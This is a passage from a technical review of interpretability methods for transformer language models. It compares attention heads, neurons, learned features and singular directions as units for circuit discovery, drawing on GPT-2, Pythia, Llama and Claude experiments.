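### Three toy cases

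In each case below, the intact model has a logit difference of 4 in favour of the right answer.

One head's OV matrix is the sum of two rank-1 matrices. On these prompts, one adds 3 to the logit difference and the other subtracts 3, so they cancel and the rest of the model supplies the full logit difference of 4.

One head helps with two tasks, choosing names and completing years. On each task, the head adds 3 and the rest of the model adds 1. The head's OV matrix again has two pieces, but one responds only to name prompts and the other only to year prompts.

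**Spare head.** Heads A and B each write 3 along the same direction. A later MLP block reads that direction and adds the total, up to a maximum of 3, to the logit difference. The rest of the model adds 1 to the logit difference.

| Case | What we ablate | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | the whole head | 4 |
| | the piece that adds 3 | 1 |
| | the piece that subtracts 3 | 7 |
| Two tasks | the whole head | 1 on names, 1 on years |
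| | the name piece | 1 on names, 4 on years |
| | the year piece | 4 on names, 1 on years |
| Spare head | A alone | 4 |
| | B alone | 4 |
| | A and B | 1 |

In the cancellation case, ablating the head leaves the logit difference unchanged, although each piece has a large effect on it. Selecting edges helps if different later components read the two pieces, since cutting one edge then lowers the logit difference and cutting the other raises it. If both pieces go straight to the output, one edge carries both and they still cancel. KL divergence may reveal the head if its pieces change the logits of other words. Even partial cancellation, with contributions of +3 and −2 for example, would make an important head look minor. In GPT-2 small the name-movers and the negative name-movers are separate heads, so a head-level search can find both, but it might miss both if one of each shared a head.

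When one head does unrelated computations for two tasks, it appears in both tasks' circuits. A shared head is therefore not enough to show that two tasks share a mechanism.

The spare head can distort the results of any test that ablates one head at a time. Testing groups of heads would solve this, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three.

### Heads with several jobs

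An early example of a head with more than one job appears in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, which traces how a small language model without MLP blocks predicts argument names in the documentation of Python functions. Head 1.4 attends to roughly the previous token in one part of the prompt. In another part it acts as an induction head, attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

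Researchers later tested head 1.4 on three sets of code prompts, each of which needed a different attention pattern. They forced the head, at the relevant position, to attend only to the marker at the start of the text. On the induction prompts, the share of correct top predictions fell from 93% to 25%. On prompts where the head normally attends to an earlier line break with deeper indentation, that share fell from 100% to 4%. On the previous-token prompts it fell only from 100% to 80%, but the average probability of the correct token fell from 0.87 to 0.40. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks would have given the head a label that didn't cover its role in the other two.

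To find out how common such heads are, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, using the outputs of its 12 heads placed end to end. Each head supplies 64 numbers, so each learned feature is a direction with 768 entries that divides into 12 slices, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

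$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is the slice for head $k$ and the bars denote its length. For every head, they took the ten features with the largest shares and read the texts on which those features were most active. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130, or about 90%, had unrelated features among their top ten, which suggests that they do at least two jobs.

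Kissane and colleagues present this as suggestive evidence because the method can err in both directions. A head with ten related features may have another job further down the list, and ten features that look unrelated may belong to one abstract job that the reader missed. An autoencoder can also learn misleading features, and people made the judgements from a small sample.

They confirmed one case without using the autoencoders. Head 10.2's top features suggested two jobs: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicting the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. They wrote prompts for both tasks and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn, and ablating 10.2 did the most damage on both. Head 10.2 is also one of the eight backup name-movers in the IOI circuit, but that label doesn't cover its work on web addresses.

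Heads with several jobs also occur in commercial models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. The head attends from one line break to the previous one, but it also does two unrelated jobs, connecting the pieces of long words that the tokeniser has split and connecting the parts of years, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters in each. They are fairly confident that the head has several jobs, but they haven't yet done the more direct test of splitting it into three heads that together reproduce the original.

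They also point out that a neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has two jobs, later components need other neurons to tell which job is active. By contrast, a head can write the results of two jobs along different directions, so later components can read each result separately, as in the two-task toy case.

In the examples so far, a head mostly does its different jobs on different texts. The jobs are harder to separate when both matter on the same prompt, as with the position and name signals of the S-inhibition heads. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found another example in Pythia-2.8b, using prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country of" and raise the logits of many countries. Mixed heads do both, and each job raises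 the logit of "Italy".

Chughtai and colleagues separated these contributions without splitting any weight matrix. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so they measured each term's direct effect on the logits. They called a head mixed if neither of its two sources contributed more than ten times as much as the other. Ablating the head would have removed both contributions and given only one combined score. This method works only when a head's two jobs depend on different tokens.

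A head can serve two strategies while doing much the same thing in both. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label a handwritten character that followed two labelled examples. Early in training, the model found the matching example and copied its label. Later, it relied on the character's label from training, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. The heads in layer 2 copied labels under both strategies. The change came from layer 1, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. When Singh and colleagues put the final layer-2 weights into versions of the model from after the initial learning phase, its behaviour hardly changed. A list of layer-2 heads would therefore look the same for both strategies.

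### Jobs that several heads share

The residual stream adds up the outputs of all heads, so a component that reads only the total gets the same input however that total is split among the heads. If a job requires a contribution of 3, two heads can supply 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, or 5 and −2.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan studied a more complicated kind of sharing, which they call attention head superposition. They trained one-layer toy transformers on skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". They chose rules in which several current tokens must attend to the same earlier token but predict different next tokens. One head can't follow all of these rules, because its OV matrix acts on the earlier token and gets no information about the current one.

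With two heads, though, a model can follow three such rules. Suppose the earlier token is always A, and the current tokens B1, B2 and B3 should lead to C1, C2 and C3, respectively. When head 1 attends to A, it adds 2 to C1's logit and 1.5 to C3's. When head 2 attends to A, it adds 2 to C2's logit and 1.5 to C3's.

| Current token | Heads that attend to A | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | head 1 | **2** | 0 | 1.5 |
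| B2 | head 2 | 0 | **2** | 1.5 |
| B3 | both | 2 | 2 | **3** |

Neither head alone contains the third rule. Someone who looked only at head 1 would conclude that it predicts C1 and has a slight, unexplained bias toward C3. Anthropic's toy models stored each rule across at least two heads once the conflicting rules outnumbered the heads.

Toy models like these show that sharing can happen, but not that it is common in language models. Other researchers have argued that Anthropic's original task needs fewer heads than Anthropic assumed, because one copying head and one negative copying head can solve it exactly. A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) packed five attention patterns, each with its own OV matrix, into two heads. The patterns shared the heads in a regular geometric arrangement when the OV matrices were sparse (mostly zeros). With dense matrices, there was usually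 no sign of superposition.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for jobs shared among heads in Pythia-160M, a trained language model. Their method, low-rank sparse attention, replaces the 12 heads of each layer with about 6,000 small attention units.

1. Each unit has a rank-1 OV matrix, so it writes along only one direction. Its QK matrix is as large as an ordinary head's, and groups of 64 units share one.
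2. At each token, only the 64 most active units contribute to the output. Training adjusts the units until their combined output is close to the original layer's.
3. He and colleagues then estimated how much each original head contributes to each unit, and counted the fewest heads that account for more than 90% of the unit.

In the appendix's breakdown, about half of the units came mainly from one head. A quarter came from two heads, an eighth from three, and an eighth from more than three. The main text says that about 25% of the units spread over several heads, but the breakdown puts that share at about half. The 25% figure matches the share for three or more heads.

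These numbers describe the units that this method learned, and another method might divide the same layer differently. Luger and colleagues note that rank-1 OV matrices split jobs that involve many output directions, such as copying, into many units. A unit can also spread over heads that are understandable on their own. For example, one of He and colleagues' units predicts "you" by induction and comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, both induction heads.

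A stronger kind of sharing would be a behaviour that makes sense only when we look at several heads together. Luger and colleagues suspect this occurs, but say nobody has confirmed an example in a real large language model. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* gives evidence from smaller transformers whose correct computation is known in advance, trained on sequences that combine several independent hidden processes. Some heads specialised in one process, some worked together on one, and some contributed to several. Individual heads could look uninterpretable even when their combined output matched the theory precisely. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that most learned pieces of a language model's query and key matrices have weight in every head, although this is only weak evidence that the heads compute something together.

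### Backup heads and self-repair

In the spare-head toy case, both heads are active in the intact model. The backup name-movers in the IOI circuit, by contrast, contribute little until someone ablates the main ones. This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for an ablation.

Suppose a name-mover head adds 3 to the logit difference, a backup head adds 0.2 and the rest of the model adds 0.8. When we ablate the name-mover, the backup's contribution rises to 2.8. The logit difference falls only from 4 to 3.6, so the experiment gives an effect of 0.4 for a head that was supplying 3. We can detect this problem by comparing the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to the logit difference (3), with its total effect, which is the change after everything downstream has responded (0.4). The gap of 2.6 is due to self-repair.

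Path patching avoids this problem by holding the other heads at their clean values, so the backups can't respond. This let Wang and colleagues find the name-movers despite the backups, but it also hides the backups themselves.

Some self-repair doesn't require a backup head. Removing a large contribution usually shortens the residual stream vector. The normalisation step before the final matrix then scales up everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer.

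Heads that look like spares may also have different jobs. GPT-2 small has several induction heads, and Kissane and colleagues measured the average attention of two of them, 5.1 and 5.5, to the token that induction would copy in repeated sequences of random tokens. When only one token of context matched, the average was below 0.3 for head 5.1 and about 0.7 for head 5.5. When two or more tokens matched, head 5.1's average rose above 0.7. They then changed a token in real passages with longer matches so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention dropped from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. A test that used only long repetitions could have made the two heads look interchangeable.

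### Two-hop induction

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found structure inside single heads that a head-level circuit can't represent. They trained small transformers, with five layers, one head per layer and no MLP blocks, on a task called two-hop induction. The model sees pairs of tokens and has to follow a chain. If the pairs include "a b" and "b c", and the last token is "a", the answer is "c".

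Musat and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of such a model, training can keep the weights within a small family of matrices. These matrices are usually not rank-1, and each performs one elementary action, such as attending to the previous position or matching a token that an earlier head retrieved. They approximated two trained models as weighted sums of 1,428 such actions. They then repeatedly removed the action whose removal did the least harm, until removing any other would have pushed the error above a set limit.

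| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the trained model | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| Actions left in the circuit | 7 | 5 |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 0.922 | 0.844 |
| Accuracy with only the four standard actions | 0.594 | 0.719 |

The four standard actions are the ones a textbook solution needs: one attends to the previous token, two perform matching, and one reads out the answer. The remaining "aiding" actions appear to reduce attention to irrelevant tokens. In the first model, the heads in layers 3 and 4 each perform a standard action and an aiding one, and the head in layer 2 performs only an aiding action. A head-level search could list all three heads, but it couldn't show which of these actions each head performs. In the second model, the only aiding action is in a head that also performs a standard one, so including it in the circuit doesn't change the list of heads.

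The aiding actions improve accuracy substantially, as is stated in the appendix, although the benefit is described as marginal in the main text. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/64, so they may come from as few as 64 prompts. In that case, the aiding actions account for 21 more correct answers in the first model and 8 in the second. The method also depends on knowing the possible actions in advance, which nobody does for an ordinary language model.

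### Why researchers still use whole heads

A circuit describes one behaviour on a chosen set of prompts, so a head's other jobs don't always matter. Head 10.2's role in completing web addresses is irrelevant if no prompt contains one. It matters when someone uses the circuit to decide which heads to remove or edit, because the change also affects how the model handles all other text. The label "name-mover" likewise describes what a head does on IOI prompts, which may be a small part of what it does in general.

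Some heads also seem to have only one job. Besides Kissane and colleagues' 14 candidates, Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text it did related things, such as picking out content the model was about to repeat. Different features were active in each setting, but the head always matched "relevant content" with "about to use that content" and then copied the content. Their best guess is that this is one general job, although they checked only a handful of examples. Such a head could easily seem to have several jobs in a survey like Kissane and colleagues', where the reader judges whether a head's features are related.

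*HydraHead* (2026) treats heads as meaningful functional units, citing the 26-head IOI circuit as evidence that this level of detail is enough to capture multi-step computations. That circuit does show the main steps, but it failed a completeness test and its S-inhibition heads carry mixed signals, so head-level detail seems enough to locate the computation but not to explain it.

The practical argument for whole heads is that testing them takes little compute. Ablating every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per prompt, and the results show where to look more closely. The QK and OV matrices of all 144 heads have 18,432 singular directions between them, and the 26 IOI heads account for 3,328 of these. A researcher could therefore search about 18% of the directions instead of all of them, which saves a lot of work if the head-level search kept the right heads. But that search may drop a head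 whose contributions cancel, or one with another head that can take over its role, and the finer search would then never examine it.

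## Do neurons or learned features make better units?

A search over attention heads does not show what happens inside the MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of the weights in GPT-2 small's layers. Neurons are the most natural units of an MLP block, but until recently most researchers who wanted small units used learned features instead. They did so because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and because early comparisons suggested that a circuit made of neurons needs many more units than one made of features.

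In one such comparison, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. However, the paper used "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the residual stream and of the vectors that components add to it. It did not test the hidden activations inside an MLP block, which are what "neuron" means here.

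Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that, on the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Their likely explanation is that the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden activation separately, which favors aligning meaningful quantities with single neurons during training. Nothing comparable favors aligning them with the output coordinates.

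### Scoring neurons by attribution

The method of Arora and colleagues is close to edge attribution patching, but it scores neurons.

1. Run the clean and corrupt prompts and record every neuron's activation at every token position.
2. Multiply each neuron's change in activation by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that neuron. They compute this gradient with RelP, treating the attention weights, the normalisation scale and part of each nonlinearity as constants.
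3. Average the scores over 300 pairs of prompts, keep the highest-scoring neurons, and set the others to their mean values.

About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of sparse autoencoder features were somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons when they used integrated gradients, but about the same size when they used RelP.

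The edges between neurons are harder to simplify. Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons and scored the edges between them, up to 500,000 per prompt. They needed about 100,000 of these edges to reach 80% faithfulness, far too many for a person to read.

They also traced the two-step reasoning question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons, and they sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. So a single neuron can have a clear role across many prompts, although more than 200 neurons in the original circuit remain unexplained.

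### Learning masks over neurons and weights

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, train masks over units of several sizes at once: whole attention layers, MLP blocks, single heads and single neurons. As in Edge Pruning, the masks mix clean and corrupt values. Training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,(D_{KL} + L_{\text{task}}) + \lambda \sum_i L_0(m_i)$$

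where $D_{KL}$ measures the difference from the full model's output, $L_{\text{task}}$ penalises a logit difference below a set margin, and the last term penalises every mask $m_i$ that remains open. If an MLP block's mask ends at 0, all its neurons go too.

The table gives their results for IOI in GPT-2 small. It includes DiscoGP, a method that masks edges and individual weights.

| Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | Neurons removed | KL | Logit difference | Accuracy |
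|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 19% | 0% | 0% | 2.45 | −0.18 | 0% |
| Edge Pruning | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0.17 | 3.62 | 95.2% |
| DiscoGP | 59% | 0% | 0% | 6.69 | 8.75 | 93.1% |
| Node pruning | 76% | 50% | 74% | 0.47 | 5.01 | 95.8% |

Node pruning leaves 34 heads, 6 MLP blocks and about 9,700 neurons. EAP and Edge Pruning have zeros because they can't remove a neuron from a block that they keep. Node pruning matches the model less closely than Edge Pruning does, with nearly three times the KL divergence. It compares better on the Greater-Than task, where it leaves only 9 heads and 9% of the neurons and has a KL divergence of 0.048, compared with 0.044 for Edge Pruning.

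The IOI circuit is also hard to reconcile with the published one. It has no attention heads in layers 1, 6, 8 and 11, although those layers contain six of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, including two of the four S-inhibition heads. Perhaps the other two S-inhibition heads are enough, or perhaps training found a solution that the full model doesn't normally use.

Node pruning takes little time and memory because it needs only 55,465 masks. Training took 350 seconds and 6 GB of memory, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33 GB for Edge Pruning. Haider and colleagues could therefore run it on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB graphics card. But it produces a list of units without the connections between them.

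*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) presents DiscoGP, which learns a mask for every weight, a finer unit than the neuron, as well as for every edge. Its loss rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer, rewards the rest of the model for guessing at random, and penalises circuit size. DiscoGP sets removed edges and weights to zero. On IOI, a circuit with 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges chose the right name every time, while the rest of the model chose it 49.2% of the time, which is about chance.

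Yu and colleagues also compared circuits for two grammar tasks in which a pronoun must agree with an earlier noun, in number or gender. The circuits shared 18% of their edges but less than 1% of their weights. Yu and colleagues conjecture that edges organise the task while weights store the information it needs.

A weight mask may find a subnetwork that solves the task differently from the full model. DiscoGP's loss has no term for matching the model's probabilities for words other than the possible answers. Yu and colleagues measured a KL divergence of only 0.02 on IOI, but they computed it over the possible answers alone. Haider and colleagues got 6.69 over the whole vocabulary, although they caution that DiscoGP's use of zeros limits the comparison.

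Selecting weights can produce a new ability. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied DiscoGP to HuBERT, a speech model, and to a copy with random weights. On a task with 15 vowels, the circuit from the trained model reached 89% accuracy and the one from the random model reached 77%. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the trained model relies on the circuit.

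### Consistency across prompts and specificity to a task

A useful description of how a model does a task should apply to most prompts for that task and differ from the description of an unrelated task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested components and neurons for both properties. It used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had at most 4 billion parameters.

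For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored all units with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If three prompts have the circuits {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}, only unit a appears in at least half of them, so reuse is 50%.

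To measure specificity, they ablated a task's own circuit and then the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on $A$ after ablating the circuit for $B$. If ablating the addition circuit costs addition 60 points, and ablating the other circuits costs it 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points. A gap of zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than the circuits of other tasks.

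| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

The same components recur from prompt to prompt, but they also recur from task to task. Neurons recur less across prompts, but circuits for different tasks share almost none of them, except for the two halves of ARC. The MLP blocks that these circuits have in common therefore seem to do different things for different tasks.

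IOI is an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged. These neuron circuits contain no attention heads, and attention heads are mostly responsible for choosing the name in GPT-2 small, so neurons may be the wrong components to study for this task.

The result for components depends heavily on how EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and its addition circuit consists of 24 MLP blocks and no heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so high reuse and high overlap between tasks are almost inevitable. Zeroing 24 of the 26 blocks would probably ruin any task, which leaves no room for a specificity gap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuits contain all 28 MLP blocks. RelP selects more heads in the Gemma models, where the gap rises to about 13 points, but the gap stays close to zero in the other three models.

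Li and Subramani looked more closely at Llama-3.2-3B, where EAP-IG found 17 components shared by all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. This weakly supports the idea that the shared components do general work, since nobody has examined what the 14 MLP blocks do.

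Which units end up in a circuit also depends on the attribution method. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the ratio of shared units to all units in either circuit, as Hanna and colleagues did. When EAP-IG and RelP were applied to the same task, the average index was 0.23 for component circuits and 0.16 for neuron circuits. Component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56. Part of the disagreement between methods may come from the set-up, because Li and Subramani took RelP's gradients on the corrupt prompt alone.

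### Circuits of learned features

Learned features can separate signals that share neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations (2, 1) when a sentence has a plural subject and (1, 2) when it is a question. Both neurons are active in both cases, so the circuit for either case includes both. A sparse autoencoder can learn one feature along (2, 1) and another along (1, 2), so that each case needs only one unit. It can also learn many more features than there are neurons, if only a few are active at once.

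Marks and colleagues build their circuits by writing each activation vector as

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \epsilon$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is the error, the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They treat each feature and each error as a node, and use integrated gradients to decide which nodes and edges to keep. Human raters found the features in these circuits much easier to interpret than neurons.

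Features also worked better than neurons for editing. Marks and colleagues had a classifier that was meant to predict a person's profession but relied on gender, because the two always went together in its training data. They removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 62% to 88.5%, while a comparison using neurons reached 75.5%. The neurons were again coordinates of vectors, so the result doesn't show how hidden activations would have done.

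Connecting features across an MLP block is difficult. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that a feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the block with a wider one whose hidden units are sparse features. If feature $a$ in an early layer has activation $f_a$ and writes along $d_a$, and feature $b$ in a later layer reads along $e_b$, then $a$ contributes $f_a\,(d_a \cdot e_b)$ to the input of $b$ directly through the residual stream, ignoring normalisation. The dot product is the same for every prompt, and only $f_a$ changes.

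*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a whole model by replacing all the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to several later ones. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* makes these graphs by computing the direct effect of each active feature, error node and input token on every other feature and on the output logits. Researchers used attribution graphs and follow-up interventions to find new mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to a review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. One of the best-known graphs is for the Dallas question, and its groups of features match the six groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama.

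### What features cost

Learned features require extra training for each model. Li and Subramani tested features only in Gemma-2-2B, which has public autoencoders. Covering their other four models would have required 108 more autoencoders, one for each layer.

The learned features also leave out part of the activations. On Li and Subramani's prompts, the autoencoders left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. Error nodes add the missing part back, but they have no interpretation. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed. Even with the errors included, a circuit small enough to read may explain little. Marks and colleagues' hand-labelled circuit for agreement across a relative clause had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

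The number of features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones. A feature for numbers might become separate features for years, prices and page numbers, and one node in a circuit would then become three. A related problem is absorption, where a general feature stops responding in some cases because a more specific feature responds instead.

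Attribution graphs usually treat the attention pattern as fixed, and so does the RelP method for neurons. Both methods can show what a head carried from one word to another, but not why it attended there. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name-movers attend. A graph with fixed attention would show a name-mover copying "Mary" but would miss the step that made it attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly describes the graphs as only a partial account of the steps behind an output.

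Features had these drawbacks and still did not solve the consistency problem in Gemma-2-2B. The table gives Li and Subramani's averages over the six tasks with EAP-IG, with the specificity gap shown as a percentage of each task's normal accuracy.

| | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reuse | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Units in the task's circuit | 2,242 | 226 |

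Reuse was at least 91% for component circuits on every task. Most of the advantage of features over neurons comes from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages would be about 13% for features and 10% for neurons.

The tenfold difference in size is partly due to the set-up. Li and Subramani kept 10% of all neurons, about 24,000 per prompt, but only 10% of the features whose activity differed between the clean and corrupt prompts, about 1,000 to 3,000. Still, ablating the much smaller feature circuits did similar damage. Arora and colleagues varied the circuit size, measured how well each circuit worked, and found no such advantage for features.

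Feature splitting doesn't seem to be the main cause of low reuse, though it could reduce reuse if different prompts activated different fragments of one feature. When Li and Subramani tested this by repeating three tasks with dictionaries four times as large, reuse stayed about the same on two tasks and fell slightly on addition.

### Are components too coarse and neurons too fine?

Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, and that neurons are too fine to describe the task in general. But low reuse among neurons can have causes other than neurons being too fine a unit.

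Prompts for the same task may need different computations. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the 256 features that IOI prompts shared left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary between prompts. This makes sense if "Mary" and "Susan" have different features. But removing a thousand or more active features might hurt performance regardless of which ones they were, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the computations differ.

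Another possibility is that one job is spread over interchangeable neurons. Suppose there are six neurons, and each of three prompts activates a different pair. Every neuron appears in only a third of the circuits, so the task's circuit is empty and reuse is 0%. Reuse would be 0% whether all six neurons wrote the same signal or each pair supplied a different fact. One could distinguish these cases by ablating the active pair and switching on another. If the neurons are interchangeable, the model would still give the same answer. Grouping neurons by the direction they write would also distinguish the cases, since reuse would rise to 100% if the neurons are interchangeable and stay at 0% if each pair supplies a different fact. Li and Subramani ran neither test. Arora and colleagues also see a need for better ways to group neurons, mainly because their circuits are too large to read.

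The reuse measure also lowers the figure for neurons because it counts every unit in a prompt's circuit equally, however small its effect. About 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama, so most of the 24,000 that Li and Subramani kept for each Gemma prompt probably contribute very little, and noise could easily change which of them make the top 10%. Even their smallest setting, 1%, keeps about 2,400. The few neurons that recur have a disproportionately large effect. The task circuits in Gemma-2-2B contain about 1% of its neurons on average, yet ablating them removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and more than half of it on three other tasks. Weighting each neuron by its score would show how much of the computation recurs, which could be far more than 4%.

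The case against components is also incomplete. Li and Subramani ranked heads and MLP blocks in a single list, and many of the top-ranked components were MLP blocks. Their results are good evidence that whole MLP blocks are too coarse, but ranking the heads separately might have produced circuits that are both consistent and specific.

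## What does splitting each weight matrix into singular directions reveal?

Singular directions can be computed directly from a model's weights, so unlike learned features they need no training. They also add up exactly to the original matrix, with no error term. But SVD doesn't show which directions a task uses. To find out, Ahmad and colleagues train a mask over every singular direction in GPT-2 small in *Beyond Components*, then describe what some of the directions it keeps respond to.

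Singular directions are also harder to interpret than features in one respect. A feature is inactive on most text, so the few passages that activate it suggest what it means. Almost every input has some component along almost every singular direction, so people have to interpret a direction by comparing inputs with larger and smaller components along it.

### Folding biases into the matrices

GPT-2 small has bias terms, constants that a component adds whatever its input. SVD applies only to matrices, so Ahmad and colleagues put a constant 1 at the front of each input vector and move the biases into the matrix. For example, $2x + 3$ is the product of the row $(3, 2)$ and the column $(1, x)$.

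In a head's attention score, both the query and the key have a bias. If $\hat x$ is the vector $x$ with a 1 in front, the score before scaling is

$$q_d \cdot k_s = \hat x_d^\top \begin{pmatrix} b_Q\cdot b_K & (W_K b_Q)^\top \\ W_Q b_K & W_Q W_K^\top \end{pmatrix} \hat x_s$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the two thin matrices whose product is the QK matrix, and $b_Q$ and $b_K$ are the biases. The bottom right block is the ordinary QK matrix. The other blocks hold the parts of the score that depend on only one of the two positions or on neither.

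The OV matrix gets one extra row for the value and output biases. All 12 heads in a layer share one output bias, so each head gets a twelfth of it. An MLP block has a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so Ahmad and colleagues decompose them separately.

| Matrix | Size with biases | Directions in each | Matrices | Total directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 769 × 769 | 64 | 144 | 9,216 |
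| OV | 769 × 768 | 65 | 144 | 9,360 |
| MLP input | 769 × 3,072 | 769 | 12 | 9,228 |
| MLP output | 3,073 × 768 | 768 | 12 | 9,216 |

The table counts only the 37,020 directions with nonzero singular values. Folding in the biases leaves each QK matrix with 64 such directions but gives each OV matrix 65, because the output bias can point outside the 64 directions that the head normally writes to.

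An OV direction writes to the residual stream. A QK direction instead adds $\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot\hat x_d)(v_k\cdot\hat x_s)$ to the attention score, so its effect depends on both the destination and the source.

### Training the masks

Each direction gets a number $m_k$ between 0 and 1. For the OV and MLP matrices, this number mixes clean and corrupt inputs, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupt, much as Edge Pruning does for edges:

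$$\text{output} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k\,\Big(v_k \cdot \big[m_k\,x + (1-m_k)\,\tilde x\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the matrix's input when the masked model runs on the clean prompt, and $\tilde x$ is its stored input from a run on the corrupt prompt.

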